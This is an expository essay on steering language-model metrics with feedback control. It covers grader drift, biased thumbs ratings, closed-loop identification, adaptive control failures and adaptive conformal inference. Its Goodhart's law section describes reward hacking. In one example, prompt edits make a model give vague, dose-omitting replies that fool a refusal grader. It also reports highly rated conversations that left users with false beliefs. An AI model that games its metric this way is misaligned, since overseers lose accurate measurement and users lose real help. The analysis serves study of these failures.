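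Li's remedy is to have the current grader repeatedly score anchors, a fixed set of examples with human labels. A change in the product can't affect these examples, so if the gap between the grader's scores and the human labels changes, the grader has changed. In simulated streams with 200 anchors and one anchor scored for every five new items, the method detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in 60 of 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With too few anchors, the method can identify the wrong cause. After a larger artificial change to the grader, a version with 50 anchors, scored a quarter as often, wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot answers.

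Li says it is common to run a 5 percent significance test on recent data every time a new observation arrives. Because the test runs hundreds of times, false alarms accumulate. On streams in which nothing changed, it raised one 75 percent of the time for chatbot answers and 67 percent for summaries. Li instead has the program place imaginary bets that the gap has moved. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that a stake ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1 in 100, no matter how often anyone checks. For the chatbot answers, Li uses ten bets, one for an increase and one for a decrease on each of five criteria, which keeps the total risk of a false alarm below 10 percent.

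Anchors can't reveal every loss of accuracy, because they never change. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a fixed grader can lose agreement with people simply because users start sending different requests. Detecting this takes fresh labels. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026), Kong, Tan and colleagues at Netflix had at least three people rate each of about 300 newly generated explanations a week. The grader's agreement with the majority could be no more than two standard deviations below the individual raters' average. This allows for difficult weeks, but a standard deviation from three raters is imprecise, and the test becomes more lenient as the raters disagree more.

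The grader passed every check during a five-week trial, so the plan for retuning it after an alert was never used on live traffic. The weekly reviews were still useful because raters kept finding explanations that met all the written criteria but were confusing or oddly framed. Kong and colleagues note that such faults can leave the agreement scores unchanged, because the problem lies in the criteria themselves, which have to change.

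### Who presses the feedback buttons

Users can judge answers too, often with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but very few do. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied how 372 Google developers used a coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6 percent. A language model detected positive or negative sentiment in the wording of about 8 percent of turns, but nearly all of that sentiment was negative, and the model's labels matched human judgment only 75 percent of the time. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found a similar imbalance in public chat logs, where negative feedback was frequent in later turns and positive feedback was rare.

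Users choose whether to leave a rating, and this is a bigger problem than the small number of ratings. Suppose one user in ten is dissatisfied, and that 3 percent of dissatisfied users press a rating button but only 1 percent of satisfied users do. A quarter of all ratings will then be negative. If satisfied users start pressing half as often, perhaps because the company has moved the button, the figure rises to 40 percent with no change in the model. Collecting more ratings would not reduce this bias. The company would need to ask a random sample of users and persuade most of them to answer.

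Ratings can also be a poor measure of what is good for the people who give them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) classified more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. Conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to the model, received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. So did conversations in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average when users had acted on the model's judgments or sent messages it had written, and many of these users said they regretted it.

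Each user saw only one answer, so the study can't show that they would have liked a different one less. But a controller that used thumbs-up as its metric would count many of these conversations as successes. OpenAI used thumbs data in training its 2025 update to GPT-4o, which is covered later.

### Goodhart's law

The corrections so far rely on the grader's errors staying the same while the controller runs, but those errors may change. In the usual wording of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Here the metric is a proxy for a goal, such as fewer wrongful refusals, and the link between the two weakens as the controller drives the metric toward its target.

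Suppose the grader recognizes refusals mainly by stock phrases such as "I can't help with that," and a team edits the system prompt until the measured refusal rate is on target. One edit makes the model answer more medical questions. Another makes it drop the apology and give a vague reply that leaves out the dose the nurse asked about. The team keeps both edits because both lower the measured rate. If vague replies become common and the grader's sensitivity falls from 80 to 40 percent, a measured rate of 8 percent corresponds to a true rate of 8.6 percent, but the old calibration would still convert it to 4 percent.

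*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) credits Manheim and Garrabrant with dividing Goodhart's law into four variants. The vague replies are an example of the causal variant, in which an intervention changes the proxy without affecting the goal. In the regressional variant, a team that picks the best of many readings also picks the luckiest errors. In the extremal variant, a relationship that held over the normal range breaks down outside it. In the adversarial variant, someone deliberately exploits the proxy, such as a user who learns which wording gets past a filter. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives an extremal explanation for language models. High scores go with real quality early in training, but strong optimization pushes the model toward kinds of answers that were rare in the grader's training data.

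Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how far a proxy can take a model before this happens. Their proxy is a reward model, trained on M comparisons between pairs of answers. Let K measure how far optimization has moved the model's answers from the original distribution (the KL divergence), and σ be the spread in true quality between answers. They prove that

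gain in true quality ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The second part of the minimum has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the most that optimization can do is find the best of those 2pM. The best of N draws from a bell curve lies at most σ·√(2·ln N) above the mean on average.

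With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, further optimization can't raise this limit once K passes 8.7. A thousand times as much data would raise the highest possible gain by only a third. The theorem assumes that the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve, and real answers may not fit that assumption. But in experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, a law of this form explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in "true" quality, meaning the score from a much larger reward model. The experiments therefore don't show how well the law predicts human judgment. The bound implies only that gains stop. The evidence that quality then falls comes from earlier experiments, which Aouad and colleagues attribute to Gao and colleagues in 2023.

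Goodhart's law describes what happens when a score is maximized. A controller that holds a metric at a target puts less pressure on the metric, because it stops adjusting the model once the reading reaches the target. But it starts again after every disturbance, and the integral rule does not distinguish an edit that changes the model's behavior from one that changes only the reading.

A company can detect that the link is weakening by comparing the proxy with human judgment on recent answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) uses a rolling correlation between the two, which stays near 1 while the proxy is reliable and drifts toward zero or below as it fails. The comparison has to use individual answers. Daily averages would mislead in a closed loop, because when a controller holds the metric steady, the variation left in them is mostly noise.

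### Does alignment have a sensor at all?

People can recognize a wrongful refusal, so the company can always check its grader against human labels. Such checks are harder for the self-improving AI systems that Beren Millidge hopes to steer by feedback. One reader of Millidge's essay, *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), replied that control theory needs a target and a measured distance from it, whereas people have only a vague idea of the target for alignment and no reliable way to tell how close a model is. If developers had both, the reader argued, they wouldn't need control theory, because they could simply train the weights until the model reached the target. Without a perfect measurement, Goodhart's law would apply to the controller as much as to any other method.

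Control theory would still be needed even with a good sensor. Training to a target once is an open-loop correction, and it fails when conditions change afterwards, as they did when the hospital chain signed up. Training again after each measurement is a feedback loop with a gain and a delay. The results on repeated retraining show that this loop can oscillate or diverge, which an accurate sensor would not prevent.

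The metric does not have to be perfect. A feedback loop can tolerate random errors if its gain is low enough, and human labels can correct a constant bias. These methods work well for behaviors such as wrongful refusals, or errors in code that someone can run. They work much less well for a question like whether a model would still act as people intend once it is more capable than they are, because nobody knows the right labels.

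Millidge had already listed the target and the sensors among the open questions, and suggested combining many tests, including attempts to provoke bad behavior and inspection of the model's internals. Developers can read every weight and activation of a model they run, which is far more than an engineer can measure in a chemical plant. But Millidge grants that using that access fully will probably take significant advances in interpretability, the study of what those internal numbers mean. For now, developers don't know how to use those numbers to calculate a model's distance from the target.

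Another possible reply is to set a more modest goal than fully defining alignment, such as requiring that each new version be no worse than the last. A constant bias in the sensor would cancel out of that comparison, so the sensor would only have to be consistent. This can fail, as it did in Fiedler's biology test, where the grader's errors depended on which model it was judging and it ranked the two models in the wrong order. People could catch the mistake because the questions had known answers.

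## Can you learn how the model responds while you are correcting it?

To choose a safe loop gain, a company has to know how strongly its adjustments affect the metric. A new model can change that effect, so the company has to estimate it again for each release.

The easiest source of data is the operating log, which records the lever's position and the metric's value each day. But a controller chose those positions in response to the metric. Engineers call estimating a system's response from such data "closed-loop identification". Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) suggests that the most common reason for having closed-loop data is that someone recorded it during normal operation.

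### Why the log gives the wrong answer

Let y be the day's error in the refusal rate, u the lever's position relative to its usual setting, and v the disturbance. Then

y = G·u + v.

G is the lever's effect. Here G = −1, so raising the lever by one point takes one point off the refusal rate. The controller follows

u = r − K·y,

where r is excitation, a random change that the company adds on purpose. In an ordinary log r is zero. With K = −2, the controller sets the lever to twice the error. Suppose a program adjusts the filter every few minutes, so that both equations hold for the daily averages.

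When the disturbance adds 3 points, the lever settles at 2 and the error at 1. When it adds 6 points, the lever settles at 4 and the error at 2. The lever is higher on the second day because the refusal rate is worse. An analyst who plots the log will see refusals rise by half a point for every point the lever rises, and may wrongly conclude that the correction causes refusals.

Solving the two equations for y and u gives

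y = (G·r + v)/(1 + G·K), u = (r − K·v)/(1 + G·K).

Let r and v be independent, with variances R and V. A regression of y on u estimates the covariance of the two divided by the variance of u, which is

(G·R − K·V)/(R + K²·V).

Without excitation, this slope is −1/K, or +0.5, and does not depend on G. The log contains only the inverse of the controller's own rule, so ten years of data would give the same slope as ten weeks. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) describes the general case, in which methods based on correlations return the inverse of the controller.

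Increasing the excitation moves the estimated slope toward its true value of −1, but slowly. At R = 2V the estimate is zero, as if the lever had no effect. At R = 4V it is −0.25, which has the right sign but is a quarter of the right size. It doesn't reach −0.9 until R = 56V.

Milton Friedman used a thermostat to illustrate the problem in an argument about central banks and the money supply. A good thermostat makes the furnace burn more fuel on cold days to keep the room at the same temperature, so someone who compared only fuel use and room temperature would conclude that heating has no effect.

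### Randomizing the lever

The company can estimate G much better from the same data if it uses r itself. The company generated r at random, so r is independent of v. The covariance of y with r is G·R/(1 + G·K), and the covariance of u with r is R/(1 + G·K). Their ratio is exactly G. In the example, raising r by 3 raises the lever by only 1, because the controller cancels the other 2. The refusal rate falls by 1, so each point of lever removes one point of refusals. Economists call a variable used this way an instrument.

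A randomized A/B test works on this principle, randomly assigning each user one of two thresholds. If both thresholds stay fixed during the test, comparing refusals in the two groups gives the threshold's effect directly. If a controller keeps correcting each group, the company has to divide the difference in refusals by the difference between the thresholds actually in use. Otherwise, it would report an effect of −1/3 in this example instead of −1.

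Disturbances that affect both groups on the same day cancel out when the groups are compared, leaving mostly sampling error. With 1,000 judged requests per group per day and a refusal rate near 4 percent, the difference has a standard error of about 0.88 percentage points after one day and 0.2 after 20. A short test can still miss slow effects. For example, people who stopped asking medical questions months ago won't start again within 20 days just because their group has a looser filter.

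Unlike the operator of a chemical plant, a company that runs a language model can also replay recorded requests through a copy of the model at several thresholds, with no controller running. For some levers, it can read the response directly from the model's internals. A replay shows the immediate effect on the recorded requests, but it can't include the requests that users would have sent if the filter had been different.

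### What delay does to the log

Many controllers act on yesterday's reading, so the lever can't respond to today's disturbance. This removes the simplest form of the bias, but the log can still be ambiguous. Suppose 90 percent of each day's error carries over to the next day, and the company sets the lever to half the error:

e_{k+1} = 0.9·e_k − u_k + w_k, u_k = 0.5·e_k,

where w is a fresh random shock. Together these give e_{k+1} = 0.4·e_k + w_k, and 0.4 is all that the log reveals. A carryover of 0.4 with a useless lever would produce the same log. So would a carryover of 1.4 with a lever twice as strong. In the first of these cases the company could switch the controller off and notice no difference, while in the second the error would run away.

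Gustavsson and colleagues show that knowing the controller's rule doesn't remove this ambiguity. Nor can any test on the recorded data show afterwards whether the model that fits is the true one. But the company can resolve it by running a different controller for a while. If it sets the lever to 0.2 times the error, the logged carryover becomes 0.7. With a for the true carryover and g for the lever's strength, the two periods give

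a − 0.5·g = 0.4, a − 0.2·g = 0.7,

so g = 1 and a = 0.9.

Their general theorem covers linear systems with several levers and metrics. Random excitation with an independent signal for each lever is enough to learn how the model responds, whatever the feedback. Without any excitation, the company has to switch between at least 1 + (levers/metrics) suitably different controllers, so it needs at least four for three levers and one metric.

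Chance variation in the readings can also make a lever look more effective than it is. Suppose the lever has no effect, the true refusal rate is steady at the target, and the daily readings differ from it only by chance. The company raises the lever by half of each measured error. When a reading is one point too high, the company raises the lever by half a point, and the next reading is on average one point lower because the high one was due to chance. A regression of the daily change in the reading on the lever's movement would therefore estimate that raising the lever by one point lowers the refusal rate by two points.

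In this case, regressing the reading itself on the lever's position gives the correct answer, about zero. But if the readings are exact and the uncorrected rate D changes by an independent random amount each day, the regression on changes is correct, and the regression on levels finds almost no effect even when the lever works perfectly. The right analysis depends on how the disturbance behaves over time, which the company has to estimate from the same log.

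### Three ways to use the data

Gustavsson and colleagues distinguish three approaches, and *Closed-loop identification revisited* (Forssell and Ljung, 1999) later placed the common methods in a single framework. The table shows the result of each approach in the first example, with K = −2 and R = 4V.

| Method | What the company estimates | What it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | the effect of u on y, ignoring the feedback | a delay in the loop and the right model of the noise | −0.25, because this loop has no delay |
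| Indirect | the effect of r on y | a record of r and the controller's exact rule | −1/3, which converts to −1 |
| Joint input-output | the effects of r on both y and u | usually a record of r | −1/3 divided by 1/3, or −1 |

The direct method needs no knowledge of the controller, so it suits a loop in which a team of people decides the corrections by judgment. It is also the most accurate method when its assumptions hold. In Enqvist's simulation with 10,000 samples, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, a direct estimate was visibly biased when its noise model was too simple, while one with the correct structure was accurate. The bias is small when feedback causes little of the lever's movement, or when the noise is small compared with that movement.

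*From closed-loop identification to dynamic networks* shows that measurement noise can also spoil a direct estimate. If the log holds the same noisy reading that the controller used, the noise counts as part of the disturbance. The problem arises when the log doesn't match the controller's signals. This could happen if graders re-score the conversations before an analyst sees them, or if the log records the wording of a prompt that the model only partly follows.

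In the indirect method, the company measures the effect c of r on y and solves c = G/(1 + G·K) for G. This step magnifies small errors in the company's knowledge of the controller. If the company believes K is −2.2 when it is really −2, it calculates G as −1.25 instead of −1. Enqvist warns that saturation and anti-windup cause such errors, because they make the controller depart from its written rule.

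The joint method divides one measured effect by the other, so it doesn't need the controller's rule. Van den Hof and Schrama proposed a convenient version, the two-stage method, in *Selected Topics in Identification, Modelling and Control* (Bosgra and Van den Hof, eds., 1992). The first stage predicts the lever's position from r alone, which removes the movement caused by the disturbance. The second stage estimates how the metric responds to this predicted position. The method also doesn't need a correct model of the noise. In a simulation with 2,048 samples, it recovered the system closely, while a direct estimate with the same simple noise model did poorly. Its random error is usually larger, though, because it discards the part of the lever's movement that r doesn't predict.

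### How much variety the excitation needs

A lever's effect may spread over several days. Suppose raising the lever by one point for one day lowers refusals by 0.5 points that day, 0.3 the next day and 0.2 the day after. If the company alternates the lever between up and down each day, the three effects partly cancel, and it can measure only 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.4. If it holds the lever at one new position, it can measure only their total, 1. If it sets the lever by a fresh coin flip each day, it can separate all three effects.

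Control theorists call a signal persistently exciting of order m if no fixed weighted sum of its latest m values is always zero. Strictly, the long-run average of the sum's square must be positive for every choice of weights except all zeros. The up-and-down pattern has order 1 but not order 2, because today's value plus yesterday's is always zero. A sequence of coin flips is persistently exciting of every order. To separate three daily effects, a company needs a signal of at least order 3.

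### Controlling well or learning

Good control keeps the metric steady, so the metric shows little about how the model responds to adjustments. In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum gave the name "dual control" to the problem of choosing actions that both correct a system and reveal how it works.

A small example shows the conflict. Suppose a company knows only that one point of lever takes off either 0.5 or 1.5 points of refusals, with equal probability, and the refusal rate is two points above target. Moving the lever by u leaves an expected squared error of

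4 − 4u + 1.25u²,

which is smallest at u = 1.6, where it equals 0.8. Uncertainty makes the best immediate correction smaller than the 2 points that the average effect would suggest. Once the rate is on target, a controller that looks only at today's error has no reason to move the lever at all, so it learns nothing before the next jump. A test move of 0.2 points in this quiet period adds 0.05 to the expected squared error. If readings were exact, it would reveal the lever's effect and save 0.8 when the next two-point jump came.

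One day's reading has a standard error of 0.62 points, which is too large to distinguish a fall of 0.1 from a fall of 0.3, so the test would have to be larger or longer. An ideal dual controller requires weighing every possible test against all its later benefits, a calculation that is feasible only for very small problems.

Gustavsson and colleagues argue that the case for turning the controller off during an experiment usually rests on an unfair comparison, because the limit on an experiment is often how much the output may vary, and feedback allows more excitation within that limit. Suppose the company in the first example can accept an error variance of 5V, and the disturbances are independent from day to day. With the controller off, it can add excitation with R = 4V. With the controller on, it can use R = 44V, because the loop divides the variance of the error by nine. Estimating G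 with a standard error of 0.1 then takes about 25 days with the controller off and 21 with it on.

For a simple system with a limit on output variance, they prove that the best experiment uses feedback and that no open-loop experiment matches it, except in a degenerate case. If the limit is on the lever's movement instead, open-loop experiments can do as well. Their practical rule is to control as tightly as current knowledge allows, then add random changes until the output varies as much as the company can accept. For a safety filter, that limit also has to account for the harmful requests that get through while the filter is looser than usual.

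### When the estimate is updated inside the loop

An adaptive controller automates the whole procedure by continually adjusting its own gains as data arrive, so nobody has to run a separate experiment after each release. By the end of the 1970s researchers had proved that several such controllers were stable, but the proofs assumed that the designer knew certain facts about the system's structure. In practice, this means the designer's model must include all of the system's fast dynamics.

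Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, simulated what happens when that assumption fails. They used a simple system with two additional fast, well-damped components that the controller's design ignored. In one run, the target was zero and a constant disturbance pushed the output away from it. The output settled with a small error and stayed there for a long time, but one of the controller's gains kept growing until the whole system became unstable.

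The cause is the adjustment rule, which changes this gain in proportion to the error times the measured output. When the target is zero, the error and the measured output are the same number, so their product is a square and never changes sign. The gain therefore keeps moving in the same direction while any error remains, and without integral action some error always remains. Eventually the gain passes the limit that the ignored dynamics impose. A smaller disturbance only delays this. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving that remaining disturbance makes the system last four times as long. When the target was constant, a wave-shaped disturbance had the same effect at every frequency tested.

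Strong excitation can stop the drift, but Rohrs and colleagues call it a delicate trade-off. A fast wave in the target counts as excitation by the usual definition, but in one simulation such a wave made the system unstable, while a wave at half that frequency did not. The excitation has to be strong enough to outweigh the disturbance and stay at frequencies where the controller's model of the system is reliable.

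In a 1983 report version of their paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues concluded that these adaptive algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. In the 1985 paper, they accepted the algorithms where a known stable controller or some other safety net can take over. In a commentary printed with it, Karl Johan Åström traced the drift in the controller's gains to a lack of information. When the target is constant, all the gain settings along a line perform equally well, and disturbances push the controller along that line. Åström summed up his advice as "don't fit a model to bad data." He recommended monitoring the excitation and, when it is too weak, either adding perturbations or switching the adaptation off.

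Brian Anderson described a related failure, called bursting, in which the system repeatedly breaks down and recovers. It could arise in the refusal loop if a program re-estimated the lever's strength g each day from recent data and moved the lever by 0.5/ĝ per point of error, where ĝ is the estimate. Suppose the true g is 1. In a quiet month the lever hardly moves, so ĝ drifts with the noise. This has no visible effect until ĝ falls below 0.25. The program then moves the lever by more than two points per point of error, which is past the stability limit even without delay, and the refusal rate starts to swing. The large swings make the lever's true effect easy to estimate, so ĝ jumps back toward 1 and the loop settles into another quiet period. Someone who looked only at the recovery might think the program had handled an outside shock well.

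Engineers responded with modifications that stop the updates when errors are small, let the estimates decay toward a safe value, or keep them within a fixed range. A timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) shows these fixes following the Rohrs example in the 1980s, and adaptive control later coming into wide industrial use. But *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, a later MIT thesis, reports that guaranteeing practically useful stability margins remained an open problem long after the theory's foundations were in place, and proposes a solution.

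### Drift and reminders in long conversations

A language model can drift away from its instructions over a long conversation, and reminding it of them is a natural way to correct it. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured at each turn how far the model's word-by-word predictions were from those of a reference model that kept to the goal. They modeled the change in this distance from one turn to the next as the sum of a pull toward a typical level, noise, and the effect of any reminder. In artificial rewriting tasks and simulated customer-service conversations, drift leveled off instead of growing without limit, and reminders reduced it. Because the reminders came at preset turns rather than in response to drift, the estimate of their effect avoids the feedback bias.

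Two experiments described earlier were open-loop in the same sense. Babu and colleagues held the steering strength of their robot model at 20 throughout a test, and *Beacon* added its instruction about feelings regardless of what the model had just done. The readability experiment by Zhou and colleagues did have a controller running. Their code discarded edits that didn't help, so the accepted edits alone would make the model look more responsive to edit requests than it is.

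Products are likely to produce this second kind of data. Suppose a monitor scores drift at every turn and sends a reminder when the score passes 1.5. Conversations with reminders will show more drift than those without, because drift triggers the reminders, so comparing the two groups can make reminders look harmful. Comparing scores before and after each reminder can make reminders look more effective than they are, because a high score tends to fall by itself if drift fluctuates around a typical level.

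The company can avoid both errors by withholding the reminder at random in, say, one of every ten cases where the monitor would trigger it. If the score then falls on average from 1.6 to 1.2 with a reminder and from 1.6 to 1.4 without one, the reminder's effect is 0.2, half the 0.4 given by the before-and-after comparison. The test also measures the effect at the moments when the controller would send a reminder, which may differ from the effect at a preset turn. Where a missing reminder could hurt someone, as in a conversation about self-harm, the company would have to run the test on simulated users, who may respond differently from real ones.

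## Can a controller reach its target without knowing how the system responds?

Learning a lever's effect takes data and deliberate experiments, but a company can skip this step for one class of problems. For these, a short proof shows that a simple integral rule brings the metric's long-run average to its target for any sequence of data.

In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) developed the rule for predictors that give a set of possible answers instead of one. Suppose a model reads customers' messages and lists the departments that might handle each one. A score measures how badly each department fits the message, and the list includes every department whose score is below a cutoff. The cutoff depends on a setting a. When a = 0.1, the cutoff is set so that 90 percent of past correct answers scored below it. If new messages resemble the old ones,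 the list will miss the right department about 10 percent of the time. If customers start asking about something new, the miss rate can be anything.

Adaptive conformal inference corrects a after every outcome:

a_{t+1} = a_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here α is the target miss rate, γ is the step size, and err_t is 1 if the list missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't. Lowering a makes the lists longer. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers a by 0.009 and each hit raises it by 0.001, so a stays level only if there are nine hits for every miss.

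Adding up all the steps gives

a_{T+1} = a_1 + γ·[(α − err_1) + … + (α − err_T)].

The lever's position is a running total of past errors, so this is integral action, as Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani pointed out in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023).

### The proof

The setting a can't go far outside the range from 0 to 1. If it is below 0, the list contains every possible answer and can't miss, so the next step is upward. If it is above 1, the list is empty and certain to miss, so the next step is downward. Each step is smaller than γ, which keeps a between −γ and 1 + γ. Rearranging the sum gives

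(err_1 + … + err_T)/T − α = (a_1 − a_{T+1})/(γT).

The long-run miss rate therefore differs from α by at most

(max(a_1, 1 − a_1) + γ)/(γT).

With a_1 = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and 10,000 outcomes, the bound is 0.91/100, or 0.0091, so the miss rate lies between 9.1 and 10.9 percent. The limit on excess misses is tighter, at 11 more than the intended 1,000, because a started near the bottom of its range. These limits are proven for every possible sequence of outcomes, including one chosen by an adversary who knows the rule.

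The proof doesn't depend on what happens while a is between 0 and 1. In that range the lever could have no effect, or even the opposite of the intended one, and the average would still approach the target. The proof also sets no upper limit on the gain. This is consistent with the earlier stability results, because a loop can have the right average without settling. With a gain of 1 and a one-day delay, the refusal rate cycled through 6, 6, 4, 2, 2 and 4 percent forever, which averages exactly 4 percent.

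Delay does little harm to the average. If each outcome arrives 14 rounds late, *a* can overshoot its range by 15 steps instead of one, which raises the limit on excess misses from 11 to 25. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) analyzes a version that applies each correction to the setting that produced the outcome. A delay of 14 rounds then splits the rule into 14 interleaved loops, each with no delay of its own, and the worst-case bound grows in proportion to the delay. In the paper's simulations, the harm depended partly on how long patterns in the prediction errors lasted compared with the delay.

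Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on forecasts of stock market volatility, with a target miss rate of 10 percent and γ = 0.005. Intervals with a fixed setting failed to cover Fannie Mae's volatility during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive rule kept the miss rate over two-year windows within the variation expected from chance. They displayed four stocks on which the fixed setting clearly failed, but the adaptive rule did well on all 12 they examined.

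### Levers that force the outcome

The theorem applies only if moving the lever to either extreme is certain to change the outcome. In the windup example, the error persisted at the lever's limit, so the accumulated error kept growing. In adaptive conformal inference, reaching a limit forces an error of the opposite sign, which brings the total back.

*Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) extends the argument to many other metrics. Its rule moves a setting against the gradient, or slope, of a loss. For a squared error, the gradient is just the error itself. The average gradient then equals the total change in the setting divided by the step size and the number of rounds. This average approaches zero, a state called gradient equilibrium, exactly when the setting grows more slowly than the number of rounds. One way to ensure this is to use a "restorative"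 loss, whose gradient can point anywhere when the setting is near zero but pushes the setting back once it is far enough from zero.

If the controller has only one lever, its average error shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of steps, as long as the push never points outward. When there are several levers, a push at right angles also meets this condition but can make the settings spiral slowly outward. The average error still vanishes, but in proportion to 1/√T. A strong enough inward push restores the 1/T rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to remove long-run bias from predictions of hospital stays for each ethnic group and of how often each chatbot would win a comparison with another.

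Few ways of controlling a language model's behavior guarantee the outcome. Withholding an answer always prevents a wrong one, and a hard token limit always shortens a long answer. An instruction to be brief may not, because no prompt can force a model to comply, and activation steering is not certain to work either. A safety filter can ensure that a harmless request is refused by blocking everything, but it can't ensure that the request is answered, because the model may still refuse when the filter blocks nothing. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the refusal rate will average 4 percent.

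Abstaining is one-sided too, because a model that answers every question may still be right, so the theorem limits wrong answers to about α of all requests but doesn't make them reach α. Windup is also possible. Suppose a is at 1, where the model answers everything, and 1,000 correct answers in a row raise it to 2. If the model then gets every answer wrong, it gives about 111 wrong answers before it starts to abstain. Capping a at 1 prevents this, and the limit on wrong answers still holds.

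### What a correct average can hide

A predictor can meet the guarantee without looking at the data. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes an algorithm that gives the largest possible set 90 percent of the time and the smallest possible set the other 10 percent. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses a similar algorithm as a baseline. For a target miss rate of 10 percent, it would give nine sets containing every answer, then one empty set, and repeat. The miss rate is exactly 10 percent at the end of each cycle, which is closer to the target than adaptive conformal inference gets, but the sets are useless.

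Gradient equilibrium has the same loophole, since a setting that jumps back and forth across the best value can have an average gradient of zero without ever coming close to that value. A company therefore also has to measure something else, such as the length of the lists. There are other ways to meet a target while quality falls.

Real controllers can drift toward this behavior. When Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani forecast Amazon's share price, raising the step size of adaptive conformal inference from 0.005 to 0.1 made coverage (the fraction of outcomes inside the predicted interval) very steady, but the method achieved this by frequently giving infinite intervals.

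Holding the average too tightly also has a drawback when nothing is wrong. A perfectly calibrated predictor with a 10 percent miss rate makes 1,000 misses in 10,000 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 30. It would exceed the limit of 11 extra misses by chance about a third of the time. To stay within the limit, the controller has to react to random variation, like the people who moved the funnel in Deming's experiment.

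Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove how strict a long-run guarantee can be before it worsens performance on stable data. Suppose the company requires the gap between the miss rate and its target to shrink at least as fast as T^(−β) on every sequence. Up to β = 1/2, the rate at which chance fluctuations shrink, an algorithm can meet the requirement and still match ordinary calibration on stable data, up to a constant factor. Above 1/2, every algorithm must do worse. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step has β = 1, so its chance of a miss keeps fluctuating even if the data never change. Their algorithm uses ordinary calibration and intervenes only when the gap is about to exceed its limit.

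Smaller steps reduce the fluctuation but slow the correction. Romano, Zaffran and Tibshirani (2026), in *Momentum Smooths the Path to Gradient Equilibrium*, instead move the setting by a weighted average of recent gradients. On their data, this made the path much smoother with almost the same long-run error, which no step size achieved without the averaging.

### Adding a forecast

Conformal PID control, the method of Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, changes the basic rule to move the cutoff directly instead of the setting a, which avoids infinite intervals after a run of misses. They call this rule the proportional part because each change in the cutoff is proportional to the latest error, although the cutoff itself is still a running total. The method also adds two parts to the rule. One of them, the integral part, applies a second correction that becomes extremely large as the total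 error grows. This correction guarantees the long-run miss rate even if the scores have no upper limit.

A separate model forecasts the next score in place of the derivative. The guarantee holds however bad the forecasts are, because the integral part eventually overrides them. A company could therefore use a forecasting model it doesn't fully trust without losing the guarantee on the long-run average.

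One test of conformal PID control used four-week forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California. The official forecasts' intervals were meant to contain the true number 80 percent of the time. During a ten-week stretch in the winter of 2020–21, they contained it only twice, while the intervals from conformal PID control contained it seven times. The method's forecasting part had learned from misses in other states, whose winter waves came at about the same time.

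Forecasting only adds noise if the scores have no predictable pattern, and in some of the tests on Amazon's shares it made coverage less stable. Coverage also began to oscillate near the end of a long series of Google share prices. The researchers attribute this partly to the integral counting errors from the whole history, which lets old errors offset new ones. They suggest adding up only recent errors instead.

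### Abstention and factuality in language models

*Green SARC* (2026) applied adaptive conformal inference to a system that limits the costs of AI agents. A fixed cutoff calibrated on short conversations gave 98.8 percent coverage on long ones instead of the intended 90, so it would have rejected work needlessly. Updating the level with a step size of γ = 0.02 brought coverage to 90.0 percent. The test used recorded conversations, and the metric was a cost, which is much easier to measure than whether an answer is true.

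Two methods for making language models more factual have similar names but work differently. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, filter out doubtful claims and calibrate separately for different groups instead of using a running correction. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its method reduced the gap between actual and target coverage by an average of 80.9 percent in one set of tests with Mistral 7B. Those tests used random splits of a dataset, so they don't show how the method would perform in a live feedback loop.

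When a model can abstain, companies usually care about the share of its answers that are wrong. Abstaining prevents new mistakes but can't lower this share, because it changes neither the number of wrong answers nor the total number of answers. An integral rule that updated only after an answer could also stop answering permanently, because it would receive no more feedback once it stopped.

A model that is wrong on a share μ of all questions must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of them to lower its error rate on the rest to α, a result that *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) credits to Kotte. This minimum applies even to a method that withholds only wrong answers. For example, a model that is wrong 19 percent of the time must abstain on at least 10 percent of questions to reach a target of 10 percent.

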